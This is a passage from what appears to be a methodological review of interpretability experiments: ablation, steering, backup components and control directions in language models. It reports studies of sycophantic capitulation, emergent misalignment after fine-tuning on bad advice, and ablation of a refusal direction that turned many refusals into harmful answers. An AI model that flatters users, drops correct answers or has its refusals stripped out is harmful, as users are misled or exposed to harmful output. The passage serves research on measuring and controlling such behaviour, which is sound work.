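Ranking components by their importance in the intact model is much cheaper, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that it can fail completely. In the proof, the model's logits are

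z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)a]w

Here q is 1 while the primary component is present and 0 after it is removed, a is the backup's activation, and w is the change in the logits that either component can produce. A third component has the same activation as the backup but does not appear in the formula.

| | Removing the backup | Removing the irrelevant component |
|---|---|---|
| Primary present | no change | no change |
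| Primary removed | w is lost | no change |

In the intact model, q is 1, so the term containing a is zero. Changing the backup slightly or removing it completely doesn't affect the output, and the same is true of the irrelevant component. Any score based on a component's activation, gradient or single ablation must therefore be the same for both.

### Conditional co-ablation

The paper's method, called CoAx, starts from components that the researcher already knows to be important, the primary set S. In the main experiment, S contains the three name movers, and the other 141 heads are candidates. The procedure has five steps:

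1. Run the intact model on 96 prompts and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate u by itself and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
3. Remove all of S together and record the new logits.
4. With S still removed, remove each candidate in turn and record the further change, δ(u | S).
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew: score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)].

The function E turns a change in the logits into one number. For a single prompt,

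E[δ] = Σᵢ pᵢ(δᵢ − δ̄)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, δᵢ is the change in that token's logit, and δ̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting δ̄ ignores any shift that all the logits share, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. The calculation does not require knowing the right answer.

A head whose effect is the same with and without S scores zero, however important it is. The score also avoids the problem with KL divergence, because it compares two effects of the same head instead of a joint effect with a sum.

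After the intact run, the method needs 283 further runs through the prompts, two for each candidate and one for S. A second proof shows what these runs capture. If S contains A and B, then

δ(u | S) − δ(u) = I(u, A) + I(u, B) + I(u, A, B)

where each I is an interaction, and the last is the part that appears only when all three are removed. For three interchangeable components, the two pair terms are zero and the last is not. CoAx can therefore find the third component if S contains the other two, but not if S contains only one of them.

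### How well it finds backups

The researchers scored each ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup name mover ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based ranking of the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after S | 0.758 |
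| CoAx | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Interactions among three or more heads mattered little here, since a version that used only pairs of heads scored 0.927, though it needed 567 runs.

CoAx's top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups. The other four may also be backups, since the known list may be incomplete. To test whether the chosen heads produce the repair, the researchers removed S and held the top eight at their ordinary outputs, so they could not respond. This caused a further loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for random heads.

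Comparing components with one another in the intact model can help identify backups. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers scored 0.93 without removing anything. This is consistent with the first proof, which covers only what can be measured about each component separately.

The researchers then added CoAx's top eight heads to the circuit. They kept only the circuit's heads active, set the rest to average values, and measured how much the preference for the right name fell when they also removed S. The original circuit's fall differed from the full model's by 0.47 logits, and adding the eight heads reduced the difference to 0.24. With random heads added instead, the difference was 0.50. But adding heads ranked only by their effect after S was removed reduced it to 0.18, even though that ranking is much worse at finding the known backups.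 A smaller difference therefore doesn't show that the added heads are backups.

The evidence from removing the chosen heads is also mixed. Preferences after removing S and CoAx's eight heads differed from those after removing S and the known backups by an average of 0.99 logits per prompt. The paper calls this a close match, but the average difference was 1.24 when random heads replaced CoAx's.

Other models have no documented backups to recover. For eight models from six families, the researchers used the four strongest induction heads as S and removed ten more heads along with them. Removing heads chosen by CoAx caused 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing random ones. But ranking heads by single ablations in the intact model found a more damaging set in three of the eight models, and one gradient-based ranking did slightly better than CoAx on average. These results show that CoAx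 finds important heads, but not that they are backups.

CoAx also cannot choose S, and nearly all the experiments concern attention heads.

### Searching for backup directions

An experimenter can apply the same approach to a concept direction r by ablating r at one layer, measuring the component r·x at every later layer, and then repeating the ablation at more and more layers. If the behaviour survives ablation at one layer but stops when the ablation covers all later layers, the later layers were writing the component back. Jalal-Kamali ablated only at all layers at once, so we cannot tell from that experiment how much of the component would have returned.

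If the behaviour survives ablating r at every layer, something else is producing it. The experimenter can then fit a second direction to the ablated activations, as in Jiang's refit check, and compare the effect of removing both directions with the effect of removing each alone. Fitting the second direction after the ablation matters because a backup may represent the concept only once r is gone.

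Comparing what each layer writes along r in the normal and ablated runs shows which layers respond to the ablation. This comparison is needed because the component along r can return without any such response. Suppose the component is normally 2 at layer 10 and 20 at layer 30, because the layers between them add 18. If ablation at layer 10 removes the 2 and later layers add their usual 18, the component at layer 30 is 18, or 90% of its normal value, although no layer has responded to the loss.

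The concept can also return along a different direction. Wang and Reid found that Ouro, which runs its layers four times, represented "Italy" in both its second and third passes while answering a riddle about a boot-shaped country. Yet the average linear map from one pass to the next carried only about a tenth of the concept's strength. A measurement along the original r could therefore stay near zero even when the concept had returned. A refit check at the later layers would detect its return.

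Cutting off a possible source can show where the returning information comes from. Wang and Reid did this in Huginn, which runs a block of four layers repeatedly and feeds the encoded prompt back in each time. When they stopped feeding in the prompt from the eighth of the 16 repetitions onward, the answer's median rank among all tokens fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. The answer persists in ordinary runs because Huginn keeps recomputing it from the prompt.

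### Regrowth in merged models

The most detailed measurements of regrowth come from Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, and concern merged models. Merging adds the weight changes from two separate fine-tunings, A and B, to the same base model. Zhu ran each prompt through the base model, a model with A, a model with B, and the merged model, and computed the cross-term

I = h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(base)

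where h is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The cross-term is the part of the merged model's activation that the separate effects of A and B do not add up to.

Zhu subtracted the whole cross-term from the merged model's activation at one depth of Qwen2.5-1.5B, ran the later layers, and recomputed the cross-term at the end. After subtraction at depth 8 of 28, the final cross-term was 0.987, 0.998 and 0.992 times its ordinary length in three training runs, and it pointed in almost the same direction as before, with cosine similarities of about 0.99.

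| Depth of erasure | Share of the cross-term's length at the end |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.992 |
| 14 | 0.944 |
| 20 | 0.843 |

Early erasure barely changed how far the merged model's output departed from the sum of the separate effects. For a merger of code and safety training, erasure at depth 25 reduced this departure by 56%.

The ratios alone do not establish Zhu's conclusion that later layers actively reconstruct the cross-term. The cross-term grew from 1.5–3.6% of the activation's length at depth 3 to 5.3–14.3% at depth 25, while the activations also grew longer. Early erasure therefore removed little compared with what the later layers normally add. The altered activations also never returned to their original course, and at the end they still differed from the unaltered ones by at least as much as Zhu had changed them.

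This is only indirectly relevant to concept directions, because the cross-term is a different vector for every prompt and there is no evidence that it represents a concept. Erasing it also leaves the separate effects of A and B in place, so later layers can combine them again, whereas ablating a concept direction might remove the information that later layers would need to rebuild it.

### Redundancy or accumulated damage?

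A large joint effect does not prove that two components back each other up, because a model may tolerate one disturbance but fail after two, whatever the disturbed components do. Disturbing A or B alone could then lower performance by 0.1, and disturbing both could lower it by 0.9, even if neither replaces the other.

The control repeats the test with an unrelated component, A′, in place of A. A′ should be at a similar depth, and removing it should reduce performance and change the output as much as removing A does.

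| Removed together | Cost if A and B are redundant | Cost if damage accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A′ and B | about 0.2 | about 0.9 |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a control of this kind. The researchers drew 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much removing them hurt performance and in how much it changed the output. The ranking score for the known backups averaged 0.40 with these groups as S, compared with about 0.94 with the name movers as S. The backups therefore became important because the name movers specifically were missing.

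Matching only the number of components and their layers is a weaker control, since most heads have little effect on any given task. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used GPT-2 small's weights to find a group of 30 heads that are well placed to pass information to one another. Removing the group's five induction heads reduced the model's ability to copy repeated text by 60.8%, and removing all 30 reduced it by 94.7%. Removing random sets matched for the number of heads in each layer reduced it by a median of 1.9%.

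Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, which have little effect individually, are redundant components. But they could account for the extra 33.9 percentage points if each contributed about 1.4 points and their effects added. Removing the 25 while leaving the five induction heads in place would test this. A loss of about 34 points would suggest that the effects add, and a much smaller loss would suggest that the 25 matter more when the induction heads are gone.

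The weakness of such controls is clearer for directions. In Pythia-6.9B, Wang removed two directions at every layer, which reduced copying ability by 89.5%, while removing two random directions reduced it by 0.2%. Removing the chosen pair also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 5,400. Removing the random pair barely changed that loss, so this control could not rule out that removing the chosen pair had damaged the model in general.

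## Which controls decide whether a result counts?

The most common control is comparison with random directions, as in Wang's experiment. It is also one of the easiest to pass, and other controls catch errors that it misses.

### Random directions of the same length

The usual control for activation addition repeats the intervention with a random vector of the same length. This helps identify effects that adding any vector of that length would cause. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), adding one random direction lowered the outcome that steering was meant to change by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 points at 32.

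At 32, the chosen direction raised the outcome by 33.9 points relative to the random run, and its negative lowered it by 24.9. Relative to no steering, the rise was 26.1 points and the fall was 32.7, so the choice of baseline changes which push looks stronger. The effect of one random direction is also weak evidence about the effects of others. Srivastav found that some larger Qwen models drifted towards English under random pushes, while most other models barely responded.

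Vectors of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match directions by how much they change the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts. For a small push of strength c along a unit vector v, that change, measured as KL divergence, is roughly

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, the first needs only half the strength to cause the same disturbance.

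Luo and colleagues scaled 960 control directions this way in Qwen3-14B. The direction they were testing, which was meant to make the model prefer true statements to agreeing with the user, raised their score by 4.23. The 320 fully random controls raised it by 1.12 on average, so about a quarter of the effect may be unrelated to the concept.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Some of the other controls overlapped with the tested direction by chance, and those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 had 73% of its effect. Showing that a direction has a larger effect than random ones therefore does little to identify which direction the model uses.

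In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran both kinds of matching at 109 steering settings across four models and seven behaviours. The learned directions shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, and the random ones by almost nothing. Individual random directions could still have sizeable effects that cancel out in the average.

### Random directions with the same variance

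A random direction of the same length is not an adequate control for ablation, because activations usually have only a small component along it to remove. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), learned directions accounted for 1.63–4.82% of the variance in the activations, while random ones averaged 0.049–0.259%.

Jalal-Kamali points out that ablating a random direction in Llama-3.3-70B changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, so the intervention had some effect. But a single changed token can alter the rest of a reply, so these counts don't show that the two ablations were similar in size.

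Jiang looked for random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. In all 32 combinations of network and task, ablating them removed at most 0.004 of the network's above-chance performance. So when ablating the probe direction did reduce performance, the amount of variance removed was not the reason.

Variance also matters when an ablation has no effect. Jiang disregards a null result if the direction carries less than three times the variance of a random direction, because the ablation may have removed too little to have an effect.

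Matching a random direction to the concept direction by variance doesn't account for a large offset, meaning an average component far from zero, because the random direction can have the same variance and an average of zero. For ablation to zero, the two directions should match in average squared component, which includes both the offset and the variance.

The same problem affects larger subspaces. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a subspace from Qwen2.5-14B throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf acknowledges that the two subspaces were not matched for how much of the residual stream they carried.

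### Directions for other concepts

A direction can beat random ones because of something it shares with the directions for many other concepts. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with other structured directions of the same size. A Llama model tested on translating English into Spanish responded selectively to the vector for that task, but a Qwen model tested on putting verbs into the past tense also responded to several of the other directions.

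*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) includes controls in its definition of success. A direction for Paris must make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a direction for Tokyo must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, show what can go wrong without a competing concept. They built one vector from instructions to reason as a Kantian, who judges an act by the rule it follows, and another from instructions to reason as a utilitarian, who judges it by the welfare it produces. They then scored every answer from 0 to 1 for both kinds of reasoning and computed

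specificity = target score with the target's vector − target score with the competitor's vector

Telling the model which framework to use raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, with a gap of 0.75 to 1 between the two changes. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors moved both scores alike. In all three models, the upper confidence bound on specificity was below 1/12, the smallest difference Xu and Sun considered useful. At the lower strength, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in a fifth to more than half of the comparisons.

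Only 5–8% of each vector's squared length distinguished one framework from the other. Most of the rest represented a general request to apply some ethical framework. During development, three steering settings passed a test that included outperforming random vectors, although their specificity was close to zero.

Another control rebuilds the direction from the same data after shuffling the labels. Shuffling is meant to remove the concept while keeping the structure of the data, but it can fail to remove the concept. If every pair of examples differs by the same vector d, then flipping the labels of random pairs and averaging the differences gives a multiple of d, and rescaling that to the original length gives d or −d again.

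A quarter of the 320 shuffled directions tested by Luo and colleagues had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original direction. Four had a larger effect than the original, and all four had similarities above 0.8. If the original fails to beat a shuffled direction, that is therefore weak evidence against the original unless the two are known to be dissimilar.

### New prompts, ordinary doses and coherent text

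Testing on new prompts catches results that hold only for the examples used to choose the direction, layer or strength. This matters most when researchers choose a direction because it passed the tests, as Arditi and colleagues did. Raj fixed every setting before testing on new prompts, and the average effect barely changed, from 12.5 to 12.4 points.

Side effects were less predictable. Raj chose 24 of the settings because they seemed to lower scores by at most one percentage point on each of three general benchmarks. On new questions, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within that limit. Raj notes that strict confidence bounds may account for some of the failures.

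Checking the length of the added vector identifies effects that never occur in ordinary runs. Raj divides this length by the typical length of the residual stream, while Shih and colleagues divide it by the ordinary change between two kinds of prompt. If the residual stream has length 100 and the ordinary change has length 1, an added vector of length 20 measures 0.2 on Raj's scale and 20 on Shih and colleagues' scale.

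The vectors in Shih and colleagues' experiments were 77 times as large as the median ordinary change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Scaled down to the ordinary size, they had almost no effect. But replacing the whole activation at that layer with one from a run that performed the task also had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at all later layers. The scaled-down vectors therefore failed because any ordinary change at that one layer and token can do little, which doesn't necessarily mean the direction was poorly chosen.

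Coherence checks catch broken text that would otherwise count as a result. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), strong steering with vectors for mathematical concepts produced text in which 94% of the words were connectives, such as "so" and "therefore". Random directions did not have this effect, so a random control would not have revealed the problem.

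Incoherence can also hide an effect. When Nadaf added the misalignment subspace to the original model, the share of misaligned answers rose with the dose to 45.4% and then fell. At the dose after the peak, 87% of coherent answers were misaligned, but far fewer answers were coherent. Reporting both the share of coherent answers and the misalignment rate among them avoids mistaking a loss of coherence for a weaker effect.

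### Positive controls

A positive control applies the same method to an effect that should exist. Without one, a null result may mean only that the method is insensitive. Luo and colleagues' sycophancy direction did not pass their full set of tests, which required it to beat all three kinds of control direction both on average and on the examples where it worked worst. As a positive control, they ran the same tests on a direction for switching from English to French, which passed in two models.

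This shows that a direction can pass the tests, but not how small an effect they can detect. To measure this, Luo and colleagues recommend testing artificial directions with known similarity to the target and reporting the lowest similarity at which the method finds an effect.

### A direction for giving in

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used several of these controls to study models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They asked eight chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, up to 568 factual questions and followed each answer with a user objection, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A flip is a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

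For each question that produced flips under some objections and not others, they subtracted the average activation before held answers from the average before flips. Averaging these differences gave the direction. It then had to pass a validation gate with two conditions:

- **Accuracy on new questions:** The direction, fitted without the question being scored, had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.70. AUROC is the chance that a random flip scores higher than a random held answer, so guessing gives 0.50.
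- **Comparison with shuffled labels:** The AUROC had to be more than two standard deviations above its average when the labels were shuffled within each question.

Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed. Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the direction at every layer in two of these models and in one that had failed, using held-out questions.

| Model | AUROC | Gate | Flips before | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
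|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | fail | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | marginal pass | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | pass | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Ablating the direction in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the flip rate from 17.8% to 13.0%, a relative reduction of 27% (interval about 7% to 47%, taking the starting rate as fixed). The direction contributes to flipping in this model, but nearly three quarters of the flips remained, so most did not depend on it. If ablation never causes a flip, the probability of necessity is about 0.27. The remaining flips may depend on other directions that carry the same information or on something unrelated to that information.

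The paper's estimates don't support its conclusion that the validation score predicts whether ablation will have an effect. The direction that failed the gate had a larger effect than the one that barely passed. Three models would also be too few to establish such a trend.

If we treat the estimates as independent and roughly normal, the data support a difference in effect between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama (−6.2 points, with an interval of about −11.1 to −1.3), but not between the two Qwen models (−2.7 points, with an interval of about −8.0 to +2.6), even though one Qwen model's direction passed comfortably and the other's failed.

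Aamir and Bin Adil use the failed direction as a negative control to argue that ablation does not disturb models in some general way. But the interval for that direction's effect includes −4.8, so the effect could be as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The direction also comes from a different model. Ablating a variance-matched random direction in Qwen2.5-7B would test the claim directly, but the paper reports no random-direction ablations.

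The positive control was a direction separating prompts with an objection from prompts without one, and it scored a perfect 1.000 in all eight models. That contrast is easy because the text itself differs. The score shows that the method can find an obvious direction, but not that the ablation could detect an effect in Llama. Ablating a direction already known to matter in Llama, such as one for output language, would test this. The check would be useful because 13% of Llama's replies fell into repetitive loops in the ablation software, with or without the ablation.

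Another weakness is that, for each question, the answers that flipped and the answers that held always followed different types of objection. In Qwen2.5-7B, a plain objection caused more flips than an emotional one, so a direction that only detected the type of objection could partly predict flipping. To check for this, the researchers computed a separate direction for each type. In Qwen2.5-7B, these directions all had positive cosine similarities, from 0.10 to 0.50, so they shared something beyond the type, though sometimes only a little.

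Aamir and Bin Adil did not test whether adding the direction increases flips, though they note that it should if removing the direction reduces them. Their study therefore provides evidence only about necessity.

### Scores and written answers

A large effect on a score may barely change what a model writes. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied refusal in models that feed recorded speech into a text language model. Their score uses only the logits for the first token of the reply:

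G = log Σ exp(logits of refusal openings) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance openings)

G is positive when the model is more likely to open with a word such as "Sorry" and negative when it is more likely to open with one such as "Sure". In four models, a direction separating harmful from harmless requests was ablated, and the effect was tested on categories of harm that had not been used to find the direction. A classifier then counted how many of the original refusals had become harmful answers.

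| Model | G before | Change in G | Sum | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10% |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0% |

The score fell by similar amounts in all four models, but the share of answers that changed ranged from 0% to 75%. This may be because Ultravox and DeSTA started with higher scores, so subtracting the drop would still leave them leaning towards refusal, as in the threshold model. This explanation is tentative because the starting scores and the changes come from separate runs.

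The score is also least reliable near zero, which is where Qwen2.5-Omni scored after the ablation. The score's sign agreed with judgements of the full text for 97% of replies scoring above 3 or below −3, but for only 70% of the ablated replies.

Two further controls limit claims about what the direction represents. Foo and Lee's harmless requests followed templates, while the harmful ones were phrased naturally. When they refitted the direction with naturally phrased harmless requests, the effect in Qwen2.5-Omni shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. They also fitted eight directions to the difference between two sets of harmless requests. Ablating these changed the score by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most, compared with no more than 0.02 for random directions. The refitted direction's effect is within the range for these eight directions, though the two experiments used different prompts.

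Multiple-choice scores have a similar weakness. Raj tested three behaviours in free text, using strengths that had worked on multiple-choice questions. A language model rated each behaviour from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended both ways. Anyone relying on the multiple-choice results would have counted all three directions as working controls.

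A score can also improve for the wrong reason. Luo and colleagues tested their sycophancy directions on questions where the user was wrong and on matching questions where the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two measures, steering improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as it would if the direction simply made the model disagree with the user.

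### Scalar rescue

Foo and Lee also tested whether the loss of one coordinate explained the fall in the first-token score. They recorded the component along the direction at the last token of the prompt, ablated the direction, and then added that component back at every token. The share of the score this restores is

recovery = (G after rescue − G after ablation) / (G originally − G after ablation)

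In Qwen2.5-Omni, the average recovery was 0.950, compared with 0.000 for a random coordinate.

Adding back exactly what an ablation removed would prove nothing, because it returns the original activation (x − (r·x)r + (r·x)r = x). This rescue differs because the ablation also rescales each activation to its original length, and the rescue adds the last token's component at every token position. With r = (1, 0) and a last-token activation of (3, 4), ablation gives (0, 4), rescaling gives (0, 5), and rescue gives (3, 5). An earlier token whose component along r was originally 1 would also end up with 3.

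The high recovery therefore rules out the rescaling as the main cause of the lower score and shows that one number per prompt can replace the different values at each token. Ablation alone does not establish either point. The random control is less informative because there is usually little to restore along a random direction.

Rescue tests sufficiency in a favourable setting, since everything else about the harmful request is still present. Adding the direction to harmless requests is a harder test because those other signals are missing. When Foo and Lee did this at an ordinary strength, equal to the average difference between the two groups, the first-token score rose by 7.24, while a random direction lowered it by 0.24. The direction therefore passes both tests on this score.

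Neither result shows that the restored value has to come from the same prompt. If the model only needs some typical value along the direction to work normally, restoring the average from harmless requests would also bring the score back up. If the direction distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, the score should stay low with that average.

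## How should the two tests be combined before a direction is called causal?

The two tests have four possible combinations of results. For each combination, the table lists the explanations that remain possible, a useful next experiment, and the strongest claim a researcher can make before running it. The table applies only if each test has passed its own controls, such as comparison with other directions and a check that the text is coherent.

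| Outcome | Explanations still open | Next experiment | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both tests pass** | The direction overlaps with the one the model uses; the tests succeed on different prompts; the effect runs through a hidden pathway | Swap ordinary values between matched prompts and score both tests on every pair | On these prompts, the behaviour depends on this direction, and adding the direction can produce it |
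| **Only addition passes** | Copies or backups sustain the behaviour; the direction overlaps only partly with the one the model uses; the dose activates a route that ordinary runs do not use | Add an ordinary dose; run a refit check and a joint ablation | Adding this much of the direction produces the behaviour |
| **Only ablation passes** | The behaviour has other requirements; the direction supports processing in general; the replacement value damages the model | Ablate to an average value; test unrelated tasks; add the direction where the other requirements are present | This ablation stops the behaviour on these prompts |
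| **Neither passes** | The model does not use the direction; the direction matters only on other prompts; the intervention is too weak or in the wrong place | Run a positive control at the same layer and tokens; vary the prompts | With a working positive control, the direction has little effect under these conditions; without one, no claim |

None of these claims shows which concept a direction represents. A direction that passes both tests for refusal could represent harmfulness, caution or the decision to refuse, and only comparisons with competing concepts can distinguish them.

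The output-language direction studied by Srivastav belongs mostly in the second row, because adding it switched the language but ablating it at a single layer usually had little effect. The switch was specific to the direction, since adding a random vector of the same length made only 2.7% of the characters Chinese, compared with 99.4% for the language direction.

A result in the third row can be useful even if it is unexplained. Stöhr and colleagues used ablation results to choose which attention heads to steer, because they had found no small group of heads that could do the task alone in their sufficiency test. For steering, a head only has to be a place where intervening changes the model's behavior.

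### Both tests on one scale

The table treats each test as a pass or a fail, and the two tests usually apply different doses. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, avoid both problems by using only values that occur in ordinary runs. They pair a prompt that shows a behaviour with a matched prompt that does not, and patch only the direction's value between them. Installation is denoising (copying the value into the prompt without the behaviour), and removal is noising. If the average score for the behaviour is B₁ on the first kind of prompt and B₀ on the second, then

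installation = (score after installation − B₀) / (B₁ − B₀)

removal = (B₁ − score after removal) / (B₁ − B₀)

Suppose a model declines to answer 90% of questions about unknown people and 10% of questions about known ones, a difference of 80 percentage points. If installing the direction raises the 10% to 70%, installation has a strength of 60/80 = 0.75. If removing the direction lowers the 90% to 70%, removal has a strength of 20/80 = 0.25.

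The gap between the two scores equals the interaction between the direction and everything else that differs between the prompts, divided by B₁ − B₀. In the example, replacing the direction's value lowers the result by 20 points, replacing everything else lowers it by 20, and replacing both lowers it by 80. The interaction is 80 − 20 − 20 = 40, and 40/80 = 0.5, which matches the gap of 0.75 − 0.25. As with joint ablation, a positive gap suggests an OR gate and a negative gap suggests an AND gate.

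Che and Li applied these tests to a sparse autoencoder latent in Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a question names something the model does not know about. When earlier researchers added this latent at about twice the length of the residual stream, the model declined almost every question about unknown entities. But installing the latent's ordinary values produced only a small fraction of the natural difference. Che and Li also tested a separate refusal direction as a positive control. It did have an effect at ordinary values, so the method was sensitive enough to detect one.

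They also tested difference-of-means directions for the same distinction between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the direction had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one. The order was reversed in Gemma, where installing the direction had a weak effect and removing it had a stronger one. This suggests that Llama has other ways to produce the behavior when the direction is removed, while Gemma needs the direction together with something else. A finding about a direction in one model may therefore not hold for the direction with the same label in another.

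Che and Li combine removal with a form of rescue. They edit an earlier layer so that both the direction and the behaviour change, then restore the direction at a later layer and measure how much of the behaviour returns. They take the larger of the removal and rescue scores as their measure of how much the model uses the direction, because each test can underestimate it. Removal may have little effect if other parts of the model can also produce the behaviour, and rescue may have little effect if the behaviour also needs other parts that the edit changed.

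Taking the larger of the two scores stops a redundant direction from looking unused. But a high score can then mean either that the behaviour stops without the direction, or that restoring the direction is enough to bring the behaviour back, even if another copy could have done the same. The larger of two noisy estimates also tends to be too high. Readers therefore need both scores, and Che and Li report each ratio with its interval.

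The result can also depend on how an experimenter writes a value into the model. Che and Li tested a set of 147 latents that earlier researchers had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. One method changed the residual stream along the latents' own output vectors. The other searched for a change to the residual stream that made the autoencoder's encoder output almost exactly the requested values. Both methods led the model to prefer the expected verb on almost all pairs, but the first reproduced much more of the natural difference in logits. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, and the two methods change that stream differently.

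### Steering both ways or ablating?

Researchers disagree about whether ablation is worth running at all. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied latents in Gemma-3-4B that distinguish its default assistant persona from characters it plays or writes about. They steered with each latent positively and negatively instead of ablating it, and gave two reasons. An autoencoder often splits one concept across several latents, so ablating one leaves the others in place. The same information can also be available at several tokens, so the model can rebuild at one token what the experimenter removed at another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to.

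Because latents can be redundant, a failed ablation does not prove that a latent has no role. Redundancy is also a reason to ablate related latents together at every token, which Danilov and colleagues do not report trying. Their preliminary check is convincing only if evidence other than steering tied each latent to its behaviour. If their evidence came only from steering, the failed ablations are equally consistent with latents that can drive the behaviour but do not do so in ordinary runs.

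The threshold model shows why steering cannot settle this. Suppose again that a behaviour occurs when a + b exceeds 1, and that a and b are both zero in runs without the concept. In one network, the concept sets both a and b to 1.2. In another, it sets b to 1.2 and leaves a at zero.

| Intervention | Concept sets a and b | Concept sets only b |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1.2 to a when the concept is absent | behaviour starts | behaviour starts |
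| Remove a when the concept is present | behaviour continues | behaviour continues |
| Remove b when the concept is present | behaviour continues | behaviour stops |
| Remove both when the concept is present | behaviour stops | behaviour stops |

Adding a and removing a give the same results in both networks, although a carries the concept in only one of them. Removing b gives different results. Measuring the component along a in ordinary runs would also distinguish the networks, but this is less decisive in a real model, where activations can have a substantial component along a direction because it correlates with the one that matters.

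Negative steering is not a substitute for removal either. At every token, Danilov and colleagues subtracted two times a latent's peak activation. One of their main latents is active on only 1–3% of tokens, so they subtracted it almost entirely where it was absent. This can show what the opposite of a latent does, but not what the model would do without the latent.

Their random controls also weaken the case for relying on steering alone. They kept a latent only if it had a consistent effect, one that appeared in at least 10 of 12 responses in at least two of six groups. Of 50 random directions at each of three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% passed the same test, so a consistent effect is weak evidence that a direction is special.

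The content of the effect is more informative. Only 15 of the 529 latents that passed the full selection made characters behave like the assistant, and none of the 86 random directions that passed did. If random directions had this effect at the same rate as latents in each layer, we would expect only three or four of the 86 to show it, so finding none is moderate evidence that the two differ.

An ablation test is worth adding because of the opposite risk. A large enough dose of a direction can produce a behaviour that does not depend on that direction, as the refusal directions illustrated. Someone who wants to monitor a behaviour with a probe, or switch it off by removing the probe's direction, could then trust the wrong direction. This risk is real, since the latent for unknown entities had a large effect at a high dose but very little at ordinary values.

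Steering can also produce the right answer without acting on the intended concept. Shih and colleagues kept a task the same but changed which labels stood for which answers. The unmodified models followed the new mapping, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match it. Part of the vector's effect was therefore tied to particular words rather than to the idea of a correct answer.

A direction can have a causal role even if ablating it has no effect. In the first network of the table, *a* contributes to the sum in every run with the concept, but removing it alone changes nothing. An ablation that does have an effect can also mislead, because it may have removed an offset that the model needs for everything it writes.

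The choice of test should depend on the claim. Steering with suitable controls is enough to show that a direction can control a behaviour. It also suits an exploratory survey like that of Danilov and colleagues, who mostly compare populations of latents and warn against treating the latents behind one of their main findings as necessary or sufficient. Ablation is the right test for a claim that removing a direction will stop a behaviour. If a backup sustains the behaviour after ablation, that claim is false, regardless of what the direction does in ordinary runs.

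Neither test is enough to show that the model ordinarily uses a direction. The experimenter also has to keep the activation along the direction within its ordinary range and, if removing the direction alone has no effect, remove the likely backups too.

### Two high rates on different examples

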